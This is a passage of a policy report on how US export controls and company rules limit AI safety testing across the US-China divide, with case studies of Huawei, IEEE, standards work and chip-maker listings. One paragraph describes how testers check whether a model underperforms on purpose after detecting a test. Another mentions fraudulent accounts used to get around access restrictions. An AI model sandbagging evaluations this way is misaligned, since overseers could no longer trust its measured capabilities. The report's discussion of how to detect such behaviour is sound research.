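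### Test questions that could help an attacker

Some test material is itself dangerous. A question about how to make a virus more infectious may show an attacker what to look for, and the answer key may reveal more. CAISI measures the detail in answers to its malicious cyber requests by counting keywords from a list written for each one. Anyone who obtained those lists would have an outline of good answers. CAISI keeps its cyber requests and its sensitive biology questions private.

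Testers can design tests to reduce the danger. The biology test checks whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct, so nobody has to write out a verified recipe. ExploitBench gives models browser flaws that have already been patched, so its developers at Carnegie Mellon University could publish it at much less risk than a collection of unknown flaws, though people who have not updated their browsers remain exposed.

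The listing probably changes little for the most dangerous test questions. An American agency would be very reluctant to send them even to an unlisted Chinese laboratory, and a Chinese agency would presumably be just as reluctant to send its own to an American laboratory. The listing does more damage to the exchange of secret but harmless tests, such as questions that check whether a model deceives its users.

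Rivals can exchange test scores without handing over the questions. Each side writes a secret test, runs it on the other's model and reports the score with a general description of the method. American testers can already do this with Chinese open-weight models. To test the strongest American models, Chinese testers would need access from the companies that make them and would have to send their secret questions to those companies' servers.

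## Access to models and computing power

A tester in China who wants to test the strongest American models with secret questions usually cannot open an account. Anthropic's terms forbid use from China, and OpenAI does not offer its products there, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). An American who wants to test a model from Zhipu or DeepSeek can download it. American designation lists explain little of this difference, because most of the barriers come from companies' own rules or from government rules about nationality and headquarters.

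### What each level of access allows

| Level | What a researcher can do | Who closes it to researchers in China, for the strongest American models |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Ask questions by hand, for example to look for ways around safeguards | The companies, through regional rules |
| Programming interface (API) | Send thousands of questions automatically and test agents | The companies, through the same rules |
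| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples, for example to see whether this removes its safeguards | The companies, which also decide which models any customer may fine-tune |
| Internal activations | Read and change the numbers that the model computes on the way to an answer | The companies, which rarely give this to any outsider |
| Full weights | All of the above without supervision, and repeat an experiment years later | The companies and, for laboratories on the Entity List, American export law |

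Suppose a model scores badly on a test of hacking skill, and a researcher suspects that it is underperforming because it has detected the test. Chat access alone would do little to help her check this. With an API, she can reword the instructions and see whether the score changes. With fine-tuning access, she can train the model on a few correct answers. If its score then jumps, it probably had the skill all along. With access to the model's activations, she can look for an internal pattern that appears only when the model fails easy tasks, suppress the pattern and rerun the test.

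Companies sometimes give selected testers more access than customers get. Anthropic has given government researchers models at several stages of development, non-public versions and data on its safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models "with some safety filters disabled", according to its *Incident Report*. For some questions, this access can be as useful as fine-tuning, but it lasts only as long as the company and its government want it to.

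### Anthropic's ownership rule

Companies based in China were already unable to buy Anthropic's services before September 2025. On 4 September, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the bar to organisations under Chinese control wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a region that Anthropic does not serve. A safety laboratory in Singapore that belongs to a Beijing company therefore cannot use Claude, even if neither is on an American list. The ownership rule does not stop a Chinese citizen at a British university from using Claude, because it concerns who controls an organisation, not who works there.

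Anthropic's main reason for this rule was that the Chinese state can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The same concern motivated many of the military-linked listings, but no listing caused the rule, and Anthropic did not cite one to justify it. Anthropic also wanted to stop competitors from using Claude to improve their own models. The announcement makes no exception for safety research.

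The suspended Affiliates Rule has a similar ownership test, but it would apply only where the owners are on the Entity List or certain other American lists. Anthropic's rule applies whenever the owner is Chinese. So even if the Commerce Department removed the Beijing academy from the Entity List, the academy's researchers still could not open an account with Anthropic.

### The copying accusations

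Companies guard even the lowest levels of access because a competitor can learn a lot from a model's answers alone. In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model and trains a weaker model on the answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar complaint to the House committee on China that month. It alleged that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to the online forum Just Security. None of the three companies had replied publicly or answered reporters when the trade site TechInformed covered Anthropic's accusation.

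The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies and has lobbied for strong export controls. Outsiders cannot inspect its logs. OpenAI's separate complaint makes the accusation against DeepSeek more credible, though OpenAI is also a competitor.

Anthropic's accusations concerned breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions, which apply whether or not a company is listed. The accusations could lead to listings later, because a company can be added to the Entity List for any activity contrary to American foreign policy interests.

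For safety research, the awkward part is that copying and testing look alike from the company's side. The accused accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each:

16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 670

A modest safety test with 1,000 questions, each asked ten times, sends 10,000 queries to a model. A company that monitors for large volumes of automated queries would notice the tester sooner than it would notice the average person copying its model, though it can also check the content of the questions and whether accounts are acting together.

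The regional rules were in force during at least part of the copying, and Anthropic says the copiers used false accounts to get around them. A scrupulous safety researcher in Beijing would not do that, so the rules more reliably exclude people who obey them than the people they target. The rules do give Anthropic a clear ground for closing a false account once it finds one.

### Bans on Chinese models

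Several governments have restricted Chinese models, mostly without reference to an American list. In early 2025 Italy's data protection authority acted to block DeepSeek's chatbot over its handling of personal data. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app for similar reasons, and Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices as a security risk. DeepSeek was on neither the Entity List nor the 1260H list at the time.

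The exception is the American ban on listed companies' AI products in Pentagon work, which a 1260H listing triggers directly.

These bans do limited damage to research. Italy and South Korea acted against a service that sends users' data to China, but a safety researcher can still download the model's weights and run them on a machine with no outside connection. A ban on government devices is a bigger obstacle because it may cover computers at a public university or state laboratory, depending on its wording.

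### Renting chips after November 2026

Researchers who download a model's weights also need chips to run them on. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so a researcher needs at least 13 of them just to load the model. Many university groups rent such chips from data centres.

American export law used to allow companies to rent out computing power remotely without restriction under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could therefore rent them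 in a third country.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that freedom. BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip export limits. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips or transfers them abroad now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to certain companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these companies, or their ultimate parents, have headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China.

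"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. To calculate a chip's figure, BIS multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

- One H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units
- Chips needed to reach the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

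The law firm Perkins Coie used almost the same rate for an earlier rule, when it equated 790,000,000 units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips.

This test does not depend on whether a company is on a list. Zhipu and an unlisted start-up in Beijing face the same limit, and Zhipu would still face it if it were removed from the Entity List. A January 2026 BIS rule on chip exports considers both listings and the location of parent companies. The buyer must screen out remote users whom the end-user rules prohibit, and a listing matters in that screening. The applicant must also name remote users whose parent companies are in China or several other countries.

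A safety team that needs 16 chips is far below the threshold by itself. But the word "aggregate" in the rule suggests that a data centre has to add up all its customers from the covered countries. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia already rents 750 H100s to Chinese companies, and a Chinese company's safety team asks for 16 more:

766 × 15,800 ≈ 12,100,000

The total is now over the threshold. Morrison Foerster says the rule covers a change of use after the original export, so the operator would need a licence to accept the team, and turning it away would be simpler. Sites that share work as a single network count together, which makes the threshold easier to reach. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

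The rule is unclear in two ways that matter especially for joint research. Morrison Foerster writes that it covers computing provided "to or for" the companies concerned. If a British university rents chips for experiments that it designed with Alibaba, the operator may wonder whether the computing is partly "for" Alibaba. It is also unclear whether a university or a non-profit institute such as the Beijing academy counts as a company. Operators who can fill their data centres with other customers have little reason to resolve either question.

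The same rule repealed the special control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, which BIS had stopped enforcing in May 2025. On paper, this makes a listing more important for weights. An American developer no longer needs a licence under that control to send such weights to an unlisted foreign laboratory, but it still needs one to send them to Zhipu or the academy.

### The June 2026 controls

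Remote use of a model, like remote use of a chip, raises the legal question of whether access counts as an export when only questions and answers cross the border. BIS had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if the user receives no code or controlled technology. The order that cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June treated such access as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this position novel and points to a bill in Congress that would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would seem unnecessary if BIS already had that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

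The US government issued a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 three days after the model's launch, after learning of a way to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique found only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, but the June letter containing the directive did not rest on that label or any other listing. According to Mayer Brown, the letter cited a power over emerging technologies and another meant to keep goods from the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The Commerce Department used these powers to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

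If the department generally applied the theory that letting someone query a model counts as exporting it, the Entity List would become much stricter. An American company would need a licence before an employee of the Beijing academy could ask its chatbot a question. The older opinions require no licence for this. The department lifted the June controls before a court could decide which view is right.

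### What allied testers learned

Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but the June order made no allowance for that work. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union negotiated for weeks, received an offer of access to Mythos in early June, and lost it within days.

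On 26 June the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, in a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The partners were all American, but the exemption also covered their foreign employees. A French engineer at one of those companies could therefore use a model that a British government tester could not.

Britain continued to have trouble getting access to models after the controls ended. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as saying this had not happened before with a major model. Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White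 House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". By 11 October the White House had reversed that decision, according to press reports cited by Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*.

Observers disagree about how much this matters. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British AI strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, considered it a loss for safety in general because he believes the British institute has more capacity than its American counterpart. The October reversal and the institute's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September are some evidence against McBride. But he is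 right about the dependence, because the institute had no right of access.

Britain is a close US ally and is on none of the lists, yet a White House request was enough to delay its testing. Chinese testers could not expect better treatment even if every Chinese laboratory were removed from the lists.

### Will Chinese models stay open?

American researchers currently have much better access to leading Chinese models than Chinese researchers have to leading American ones. Export law does not change this, because published models are not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), as the National Law Review notes. Chinese researchers still have access to some American models, since American companies publish some weights too.

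The further open models trail closed ones, the less researchers can learn about closed models by studying them. In June 2026, Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at perhaps five to seven months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). A finding about an open model may therefore apply to closed models from half a year earlier, but researchers cannot use open models to discover a problem that first appears in the most advanced closed models.

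This openness depends on a handful of Chinese companies, and they have reasons to reconsider it. Publishing the weights becomes more dangerous as their models get better at hacking, and at least one company, Zhipu, has begun to hesitate, delaying GLM-5.3 by two weeks. Beijing could also decide that such models are too valuable or too risky to give away, as Washington briefly did with Fable 5. But publishing weights gains Chinese companies users abroad, including some who would not trust a service in China with their data, so many ordinary models will probably stay open even if the most capable ones do not.

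American companies look less likely to share their models. They keep their best weights secret for commercial reasons unrelated to China, and the copying accusations have made them warier of ordinary customers too. The repeal of the control on weights removed one legal obstacle, but no American company had been holding back its strongest model because of that control.

Researchers can protect themselves against part of the risk by archiving today's Chinese models, so that they can keep studying them and checking earlier results even if the next generation is never released publicly.

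## Huawei, peer review and technical standards

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms network equipment, and 68 of its non-US affiliates to the Entity List. Huawei's staff reviewed papers for American journals and wrote technical standards alongside American competitors, and it was unclear how much of this work could continue. American engineers therefore had to work out what they could share with a Chinese company on the list several years before AI laboratories did.

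The published grounds for listing Huawei included a New York indictment that accused the company and some affiliates of breaking American law and using deception to avoid detection, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). Although these grounds were not military, the listing carried much the same licence requirement and presumption of denial as the Beijing academy's listing six years later.

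### Eleven days at IEEE

IEEE, the engineers' association, is a New York corporation that sponsors more than 1,800 conferences a year. Six days after the listing, IEEE (2019) issued guidance on dealing with Huawei employees. They could remain members, buy publications, attend open conferences and submit papers. But they could not see anyone else's manuscript until IEEE had accepted it, which in effect barred them from peer review, since reviewers help decide whether to accept a paper.

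Chinese scientists protested within days. The China Computer Federation suspended ties with IEEE and said it would remove some IEEE journals from its list, TechNode reported. Ten Chinese societies, including the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, signed a joint letter of condemnation.

On 2 June, eleven days after issuing its first guidance, IEEE (2019) replaced that guidance and let Huawei's employees review and edit papers again. The Commerce Department had told IEEE that export controls did not apply to its publishing, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process* (2019). The department did not change any rule. Peer review already fell under the exclusion for published information, and IEEE's first guidance had quoted the part of that exclusion on open conferences.

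IEEE still kept Huawei's employees out of closed technical discussions. Its new statement no longer mentioned this ban, but the Q&A it issued the same day included it. Huawei's employees could attend closed committee meetings about elections or logistics, but not about technology. They could join a technical email list only if the list was open or had a public archive. IEEE told people to ask their own lawyers about private conversations.

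Reviewers read unpublished work in confidence, so peer review is hard to classify under that distinction. IEEE could allow it because the authors intend to publish the work.

IEEE also had to decide who counted as part of Huawei. An employee of a listed company's unlisted subsidiary could take part freely as an individual. But in groups whose members are companies, IEEE treated the employee as the parent company's representative, because the parent could take over the subsidiary's membership and direct its vote.

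The NeurIPS dispute of 2026 followed much the same course, and the same Chinese federation threatened to stop recommending the conference. Unlike NeurIPS, IEEE had been working from the right list. Both organisations quickly reversed their bans because the law had never required them.

### Five years of repairs to standards work

Standards took much longer to sort out because the law itself was the obstacle. A technical standard sets common rules for products, so that one company's phone works on another's network. Engineers from competing companies write it together and show one another unpublished details. An American who does this with a Huawei engineer present may be exporting technology to a listed company.

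The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) recognized the problem early. Its *Temporary General License* (2019) appeared on the same day as IEEE's first guidance and named IEEE among the bodies where Americans could work with Huawei on standards for 5G mobile networks. BIS then changed the arrangements four times.

| Date | What Americans could share without a new licence | With whom | What remained uncovered |
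|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Whatever 5G standards work required, on the terms that applied before the listing | Huawei and its 68 listed affiliates | All other standards; the permission lasted only 90 days |
| August 2019 | Published information only | Anyone | Unpublished drafts and details |
| June 2020 | Low-level technology, but not software | Huawei and 114 affiliates, within a recognised type of standards organisation | Other listed companies |
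| September 2022 | Low-level technology and software, and some encryption | All organisations on the Entity List | Licence requirements from other rules, such as those on military end users |
| July 2024 | The same items | Recipients under all of BIS's end-user rules | More sensitive items, standards that nobody will publish, and contact outside standards work |

"Low-level" here means items that BIS labels EAR99 or controls only for anti-terrorism reasons.

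The August 2019 change was a step backwards. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the temporary licence, it removed the 5G clause because it considered existing rules sufficient (*Temporary General License*, 2019). In an accompanying opinion, BIS warned that giving Huawei any technology subject to the Export Administration Regulations was prohibited without a licence. Companies could still share public information, which engineers can do without a working group. BIS withdrew the opinion ten months later.

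The U.S. Department of Commerce replaced the opinion with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020). The department presented the rule as returning American industry to its position before Huawei's listing, as far as the Entity List was concerned. BIS received 22 relevant comments, 18 of them from associations and industry organisations, but most warned that companies were still uncertain.

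The main complaint about the permission was that it covered only Huawei. Other listed companies also took part in standards work, and the organisers often did not know who employed the participants. An American engineer with permission to share a draft with Huawei could therefore still break the law if another participant worked for a different listed company.

In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the permission for standards work to everyone on the Entity List and expanded it to cover software. But since June 2020 BIS had listed more than 400 organisations that also needed licences under another provision, and the new permission did not lift those requirements.

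The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* closed this gap in July 2024. BIS declared that the material itself was not subject to the EAR when Americans released it for standards work, and stopped listing which recipients qualified. Companies no longer have to identify who is attending a standards meeting before their engineers speak.

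### The present test

Under section 734.10 of the regulations, an American can share technology or software without a licence if all three of these conditions hold:

1. The release is for a standards-related activity, such as writing, revising, interpreting or applying a standard, or checking whether a product conforms to it.
2. The item is EAR99, or BIS controls it only for anti-terrorism reasons, or it belongs to a specified group of encryption software and technology.
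3. The standard is already published, or the work is meant to produce a published one.

This exclusion is broader than the one for published information because participants have to publish only the standard, not everything they share while writing it. For example, an American engineer could give Huawei an EAR99 program that checks whether phones meet a draft standard, and her company could keep the program secret afterwards. The organisation may also charge for the finished standard or reserve it for members, as long as anyone interested can pay and join.

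But if she tells the Huawei engineer over dinner about an unpublished product unrelated to the standard, the exclusion does not cover that conversation. Some commenters wanted BIS to cover members' discussions of emerging issues and industry trends too, but BIS did not add them to its definition. Another commenter described "plugfests", confidential events where competitors connect unreleased products to find out why they don't work together. BIS did not mention plugfests in its reply, although its definition includes implementing a standard.

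The July 2024 rule still appears to be in force. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"*, a guide for open-source developers, treats it as the latest version. *Patents and standards-related activity*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), included the section in June 2025, and a January 2026 copy of the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* still had it under the same heading. The wording under that heading may have changed, and BIS issued the rule as "interim final", so a company that relies on it should check the current text.

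### What BIS conceded

In its 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security was unusually frank about over-compliance. It wrote that American companies "stopped sharing information and data in international standards bodies," partly because listed organisations other than Huawei took part. Standards bodies also came to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. One commenter expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend.

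BIS gave no figures for how much sharing stopped, and it drew on comments from companies that wanted looser rules. But it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the side effects of its own controls.

BIS acted because of competition with China. It argued that losing American leadership in standards was a national security threat that far outweighed the risk of releasing low-level technology. *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that Huawei held more patents essential to 5G standards than any other company, and that Chinese companies together held a third of them. If American engineers stayed away from the meetings, their Chinese competitors would set the standards for everyone's products.

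### Would a listed company withhold a security flaw?

Some commenters made a different argument, closer to the concerns of AI safety. Listed companies are large and find security flaws in hardware and software that others use. One commenter warned that if the United States shut these companies out of standards work, they might develop competing standards and keep the flaws they found to themselves. Another complained that its organisation was missing time-sensitive information about cyber incidents because the existing permission did not cover exchanging it.

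This was a prediction, and BIS's summary of the comments includes no case of a company concealing a flaw. The Entity List also did not forbid Huawei to report flaws to Americans. The commenter argued from incentives and habits that engineers who never meet are less likely to warn one another.

BIS replied that it understood the security implications, and it excluded standards work from the EAR. This addressed the first commenter's concern fairly well but helped the second less, because the exclusion doesn't cover incident warnings unrelated to a standard.

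BIS had already made a separate exception for warnings *to* Huawei. The temporary licence of May 2019 let Americans tell Huawei about security flaws in its products. When BIS let that licence lapse in August 2020, it kept only this permission. Companies had persuaded it that millions of people would go on using Huawei equipment whatever the US government thought of the company, and that unfixed flaws endangered everyone connected to that equipment.

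The surviving permission covers only information about flaws in items that Huawei or its affiliates own, possess or control, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Commerce Department Further Clamps Down on Huawei*. The disclosure must also relate to security research critical to keeping working networks and equipment reliable. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* stresses that the permission serves this purpose alone. A flaw in a product that nobody has installed yet would probably not qualify.

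### Britain's Huawei testing centre

Britain took a different approach to Huawei, a supplier it did not trust, by letting it sell network equipment and having a special laboratory inspect the equipment. The laboratory, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. A Huawei company owns it, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directs its work. Its staff need the security clearance that the intelligence services require.

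An oversight board supervises the centre. The head of the NCSC chairs the board, and a Huawei executive is deputy chair. The accountants Ernst & Young check every year that the centre is independent of Huawei's headquarters. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) reports that the centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020 and produced 30 reports that year. Huawei gives the centre source code, and the NCSC expects inspectors to be able to match that code to the software running in British networks. Otherwise, they might be examining a clean copy while operators ran different software.

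The HCSEC Oversight Board became less confident in the security of Huawei's equipment as inspectors learned more about it. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the board was satisfied that any risks to national security had been sufficiently dealt with. Two years later, in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, it could give "only limited assurance" that they had been. By 2019 the centre had evaluated more than three dozen products and found serious problems, which the board did not attribute to Chinese state interference, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). The board blamed poor basic engineering and warned that a range of attackers could exploit the resulting flaws, the South China Morning Post reported. The following year's report again offered only limited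 assurance, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*.

The centre could find individual flaws much faster than it could change how Huawei wrote software. In 2020 Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported. The company was also replacing an outdated operating system on a very large number of circuit boards. Huawei and the British operators had updated 17% of them by the end of 2019 and dealt with another 35% during 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left 25% to be dealt with. But the oversight board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering in 2020.

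The centre also depended on Huawei's cooperation. In 2020, six of the nine hardware deliveries it requested arrived late, although the board judged that this did not harm the centre's work.

American export controls then nearly stopped the inspections, which Britain used to manage the same security risk that the controls were aimed at. The listing covered Huawei's British business, including the centre. At first the NCSC thought it could cope, because many of Huawei's products contained too little American technology to fall under the controls and Huawei had stockpiled parts. In May 2020 the United States extended its rules to items made abroad with American technology or tools. The NCSC concluded in July that Huawei could no longer send affected equipment, or details such as designs, to its own testing centre.

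On 1 November 2020, Huawei and the NCSC got around this by moving the centre into a new company that was not on the Entity List. The board called the move the only way to keep the centre running. But Huawei remained the new company's indirect parent, so the Affiliates Rule, when in force, could block a similar arrangement.

The new company also could not spare Huawei from having to redesign its products with other companies' chips, or build chips without American tools, which the NCSC called "a truly Herculean task". The inspectors would have to examine unfamiliar equipment made in a hurry with untested tools, by a company whose software engineering they already distrusted. The NCSC therefore advised operators not to use the redesigned 5G equipment. It kept fibre broadband equipment in the inspection programme for a transitional period, because only one other supplier was available and depending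 on a single company would have been riskier. The oversight board expected the centre to receive far fewer new products to test.

The American rules did much to reduce the centre's work, though they did not shut it down. Huawei's poor engineering record also contributed, since the NCSC might have been more willing to accept redesigned equipment from a company it considered competent.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

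Some of what the telecoms companies won applies directly to AI laboratories. A Zhipu engineer may review papers for an American journal, and Americans may share low-level technology with him when they work together on an AI standard for publication. In 2022 BIS asked whether its standards permission was broad enough for AI, but the 2024 rule has no special provision for AI.

The permission to report security flaws covers only Huawei and its affiliates. An American who finds a flaw in a Huawei router on a working network can warn Huawei privately, but the rules are unclear on whether she could privately warn Zhipu about a flaw in its model.

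AI safety researchers have less corporate support than the telecoms engineers had. American companies stood to lose influence over 5G if their engineers stayed out of standards meetings, yet BIS still took more than five years to give them a workable rule. American AI companies have no comparable interest in sharing safety tests with Zhipu or the Beijing academy, and the two largest have accused Chinese competitors of copying their models.

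The Banbury arrangement would also be hard to repeat. Huawei opened its source code because it wanted to sell equipment to British operators, and the British government could refuse to allow it. An American agency has much less to offer a Chinese AI company whose products it already discourages people from using. Its one advantage over the British inspectors is that it can download an open-weight model without asking anyone. But inspectors can trace a flaw in source code to a particular line, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers, so testers mostly have to infer what is wrong from how the model behaves. Huawei could also repair equipment already in British networks, while nobody can recall the copies of an open model.

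The hardest distinction to draw is between a repair and an improvement. In August 2019 BIS let companies send Huawei security patches only if the software "does not enhance the functional capacities" of the original. Telecoms engineers can usually tell the two apart, but AI researchers often can't because some safety techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also make models more capable.

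## What listing did in the semiconductor industry

The chip industry's experience helps show whether listing AI companies would cut the flow of knowledge between two countries, and whether the threat of listing could persuade a rival to admit inspectors. Economists have measured the effects of listings in some detail, but most of their studies cover listed Chinese companies of every kind, not only chipmakers. The evidence on inspections comes from a policy that BIS adopted in October 2022.

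### Three chip makers on the Entity List

BIS listed Fujian Jinhua, which makes memory chips, on 30 October 2018. The Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd to the Entity List* (2018) gives a largely commercial reason: Jinhua was about to finish substantial new production capacity, probably using American technology, which threatened the long-term viability of American suppliers. Two days later the Justice Department charged the company with stealing trade secrets from Micron, an American competitor. A federal judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024.

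BIS also listed SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, in December 2020 because of its activities with the Chinese military-industrial complex, but on milder terms than Jinhua's. International Trade Compliance Update reports that Jinhua needs a licence for every item subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial for all of them. For SMIC, BIS presumes denial only for items uniquely required to make the most advanced chips, at 10 nanometres or below. BIS can therefore vary a listing's restrictions by how sensitive the item is, though it did not do so for the Beijing academy.

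BIS added YMTC, another memory chip maker, on 16 December 2022 in a large batch. International Trade Insights' *BIS Adds 35 Chinese Entities to Entity List* (2022) summarises the grounds for the batch as military modernisation, human rights violations and the risk that goods would be diverted to other users.

### American suppliers dropped unlisted customers too

An American supplier must stop unlicensed sales to a customer on the Entity List. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, found that suppliers to listed companies also dropped Chinese customers that were on no list. The study compared two groups of American companies, similar in size and in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after. One group had Chinese customers that BIS put on the Entity List, the military end-user list or the milder Unverified List. The other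 group exported only to unlisted Chinese firms.

After a listing, the affected suppliers ended 50–75% more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers than they otherwise would have, and started 60–68% fewer with new Chinese customers. The 50–75% increase is from a low base, since an affected supplier ended only about one such relationship every two years on average.

Some of this caution makes legal sense. A supplier can be liable if its customer passes goods on to a listed firm, and the suspended Affiliates Rule would require it to make more checks. But Crosignani and colleagues also suggest that a listing is a "wake-up call" about future controls, and acting on that expectation is closer to over-compliance. A university has the same worries about an unlisted Chinese laboratory, but would lose much less money by avoiding it.

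In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares had an abnormal return of -2.5%, which cost the average supplier $857 million in market value and all 156 suppliers about $130 billion. Their revenues fell by 8.6% and their workforces by 6.6%. Over three years, they did not replace the lost Chinese customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

The listed Chinese companies adjusted faster. They replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Non-American companies that already sold to them earned more. ASML, a Dutch company that makes chip-printing machines, kept selling to large Chinese firms for years before the Dutch government restricted those exports.

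But a new supplier may not be as good as the old one. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared 149 Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar unlisted companies between 2012 and 2024. It estimated that a listing reduced revenue by 58% and employment by 33% on average, and revenue fell fastest among electronics and computer firms. It found no significant effect on solvency. However, it included only companies with at least three years of accounts after listing, so it would have missed any that closed soon afterwards.

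Individual companies can do much better than the average. The Wire China reports that YMTC is heading for a record share offering because of the AI boom.

### What happened to research

*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), provides the best evidence on the flow of knowledge. The researchers matched companies on the Entity List with unlisted Chinese companies in the same sector that had similar patent histories. After a listing, a company applied for 9.9% fewer patents, or 14.0% fewer when patents were weighted by how often they were later cited.

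Patenting fell only among listed companies that had worked with American inventors before, as one would expect if listing had cut off knowledge as well as goods. After being listed, companies also had fewer American co-inventors per patent and more from advanced Asian economies such as Japan and South Korea.

The listings also hurt some American companies. After BIS listed Chinese companies in a technical field, American companies in that field that had worked with Chinese inventors filed fewer patents.

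But several studies that Albertson and colleagues cite found more patenting or research spending after a listing. One of them, *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), found that research intensity at listed manufacturers rose by 16.58% the following year, partly because of government subsidies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty chip companies that found no evidence that export controls had hindered innovation.

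These results are easier to reconcile than they look. A company can spend more on research and get less from it, because it has to reinvent what an American partner used to explain. Research intensity is also usually research spending divided by sales, so it rises when sales fall. If a company keeps its research budget constant and loses 14% of its sales, the ratio goes up by about 16%:

1 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.16

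The studies of patenting disagree more directly. The World Bank paper is better evidence about knowledge because it tracked who the inventors worked with.

Papers resemble what safety researchers exchange more closely than patents do. In *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration*, Lu and Xiao (2025) studied the Seven Sons of National Defence, a group of Chinese universities that were all on the Entity List by the end of 2020. The number of papers these universities wrote with American institutions grew from 2007 to 2019 and then fell. Their papers with other Chinese institutions and with partners in other countries kept increasing until 2023, so the pandemic alone cannot explain the drop.

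The listings cannot explain the whole decline in joint papers either, because American officials were also refusing visas to students and staff from these universities, and the China Initiative was under way. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) estimate that this campaign, which put nobody on a list, reduced the yearly citations of affected Chinese researchers by 6%. Lu and Xiao call their findings preliminary and do not claim to have measured a causal effect. Still, joint papers are mostly open research, which the Entity List does not restrict, so any decline the listings did cause was largely over-compliance.

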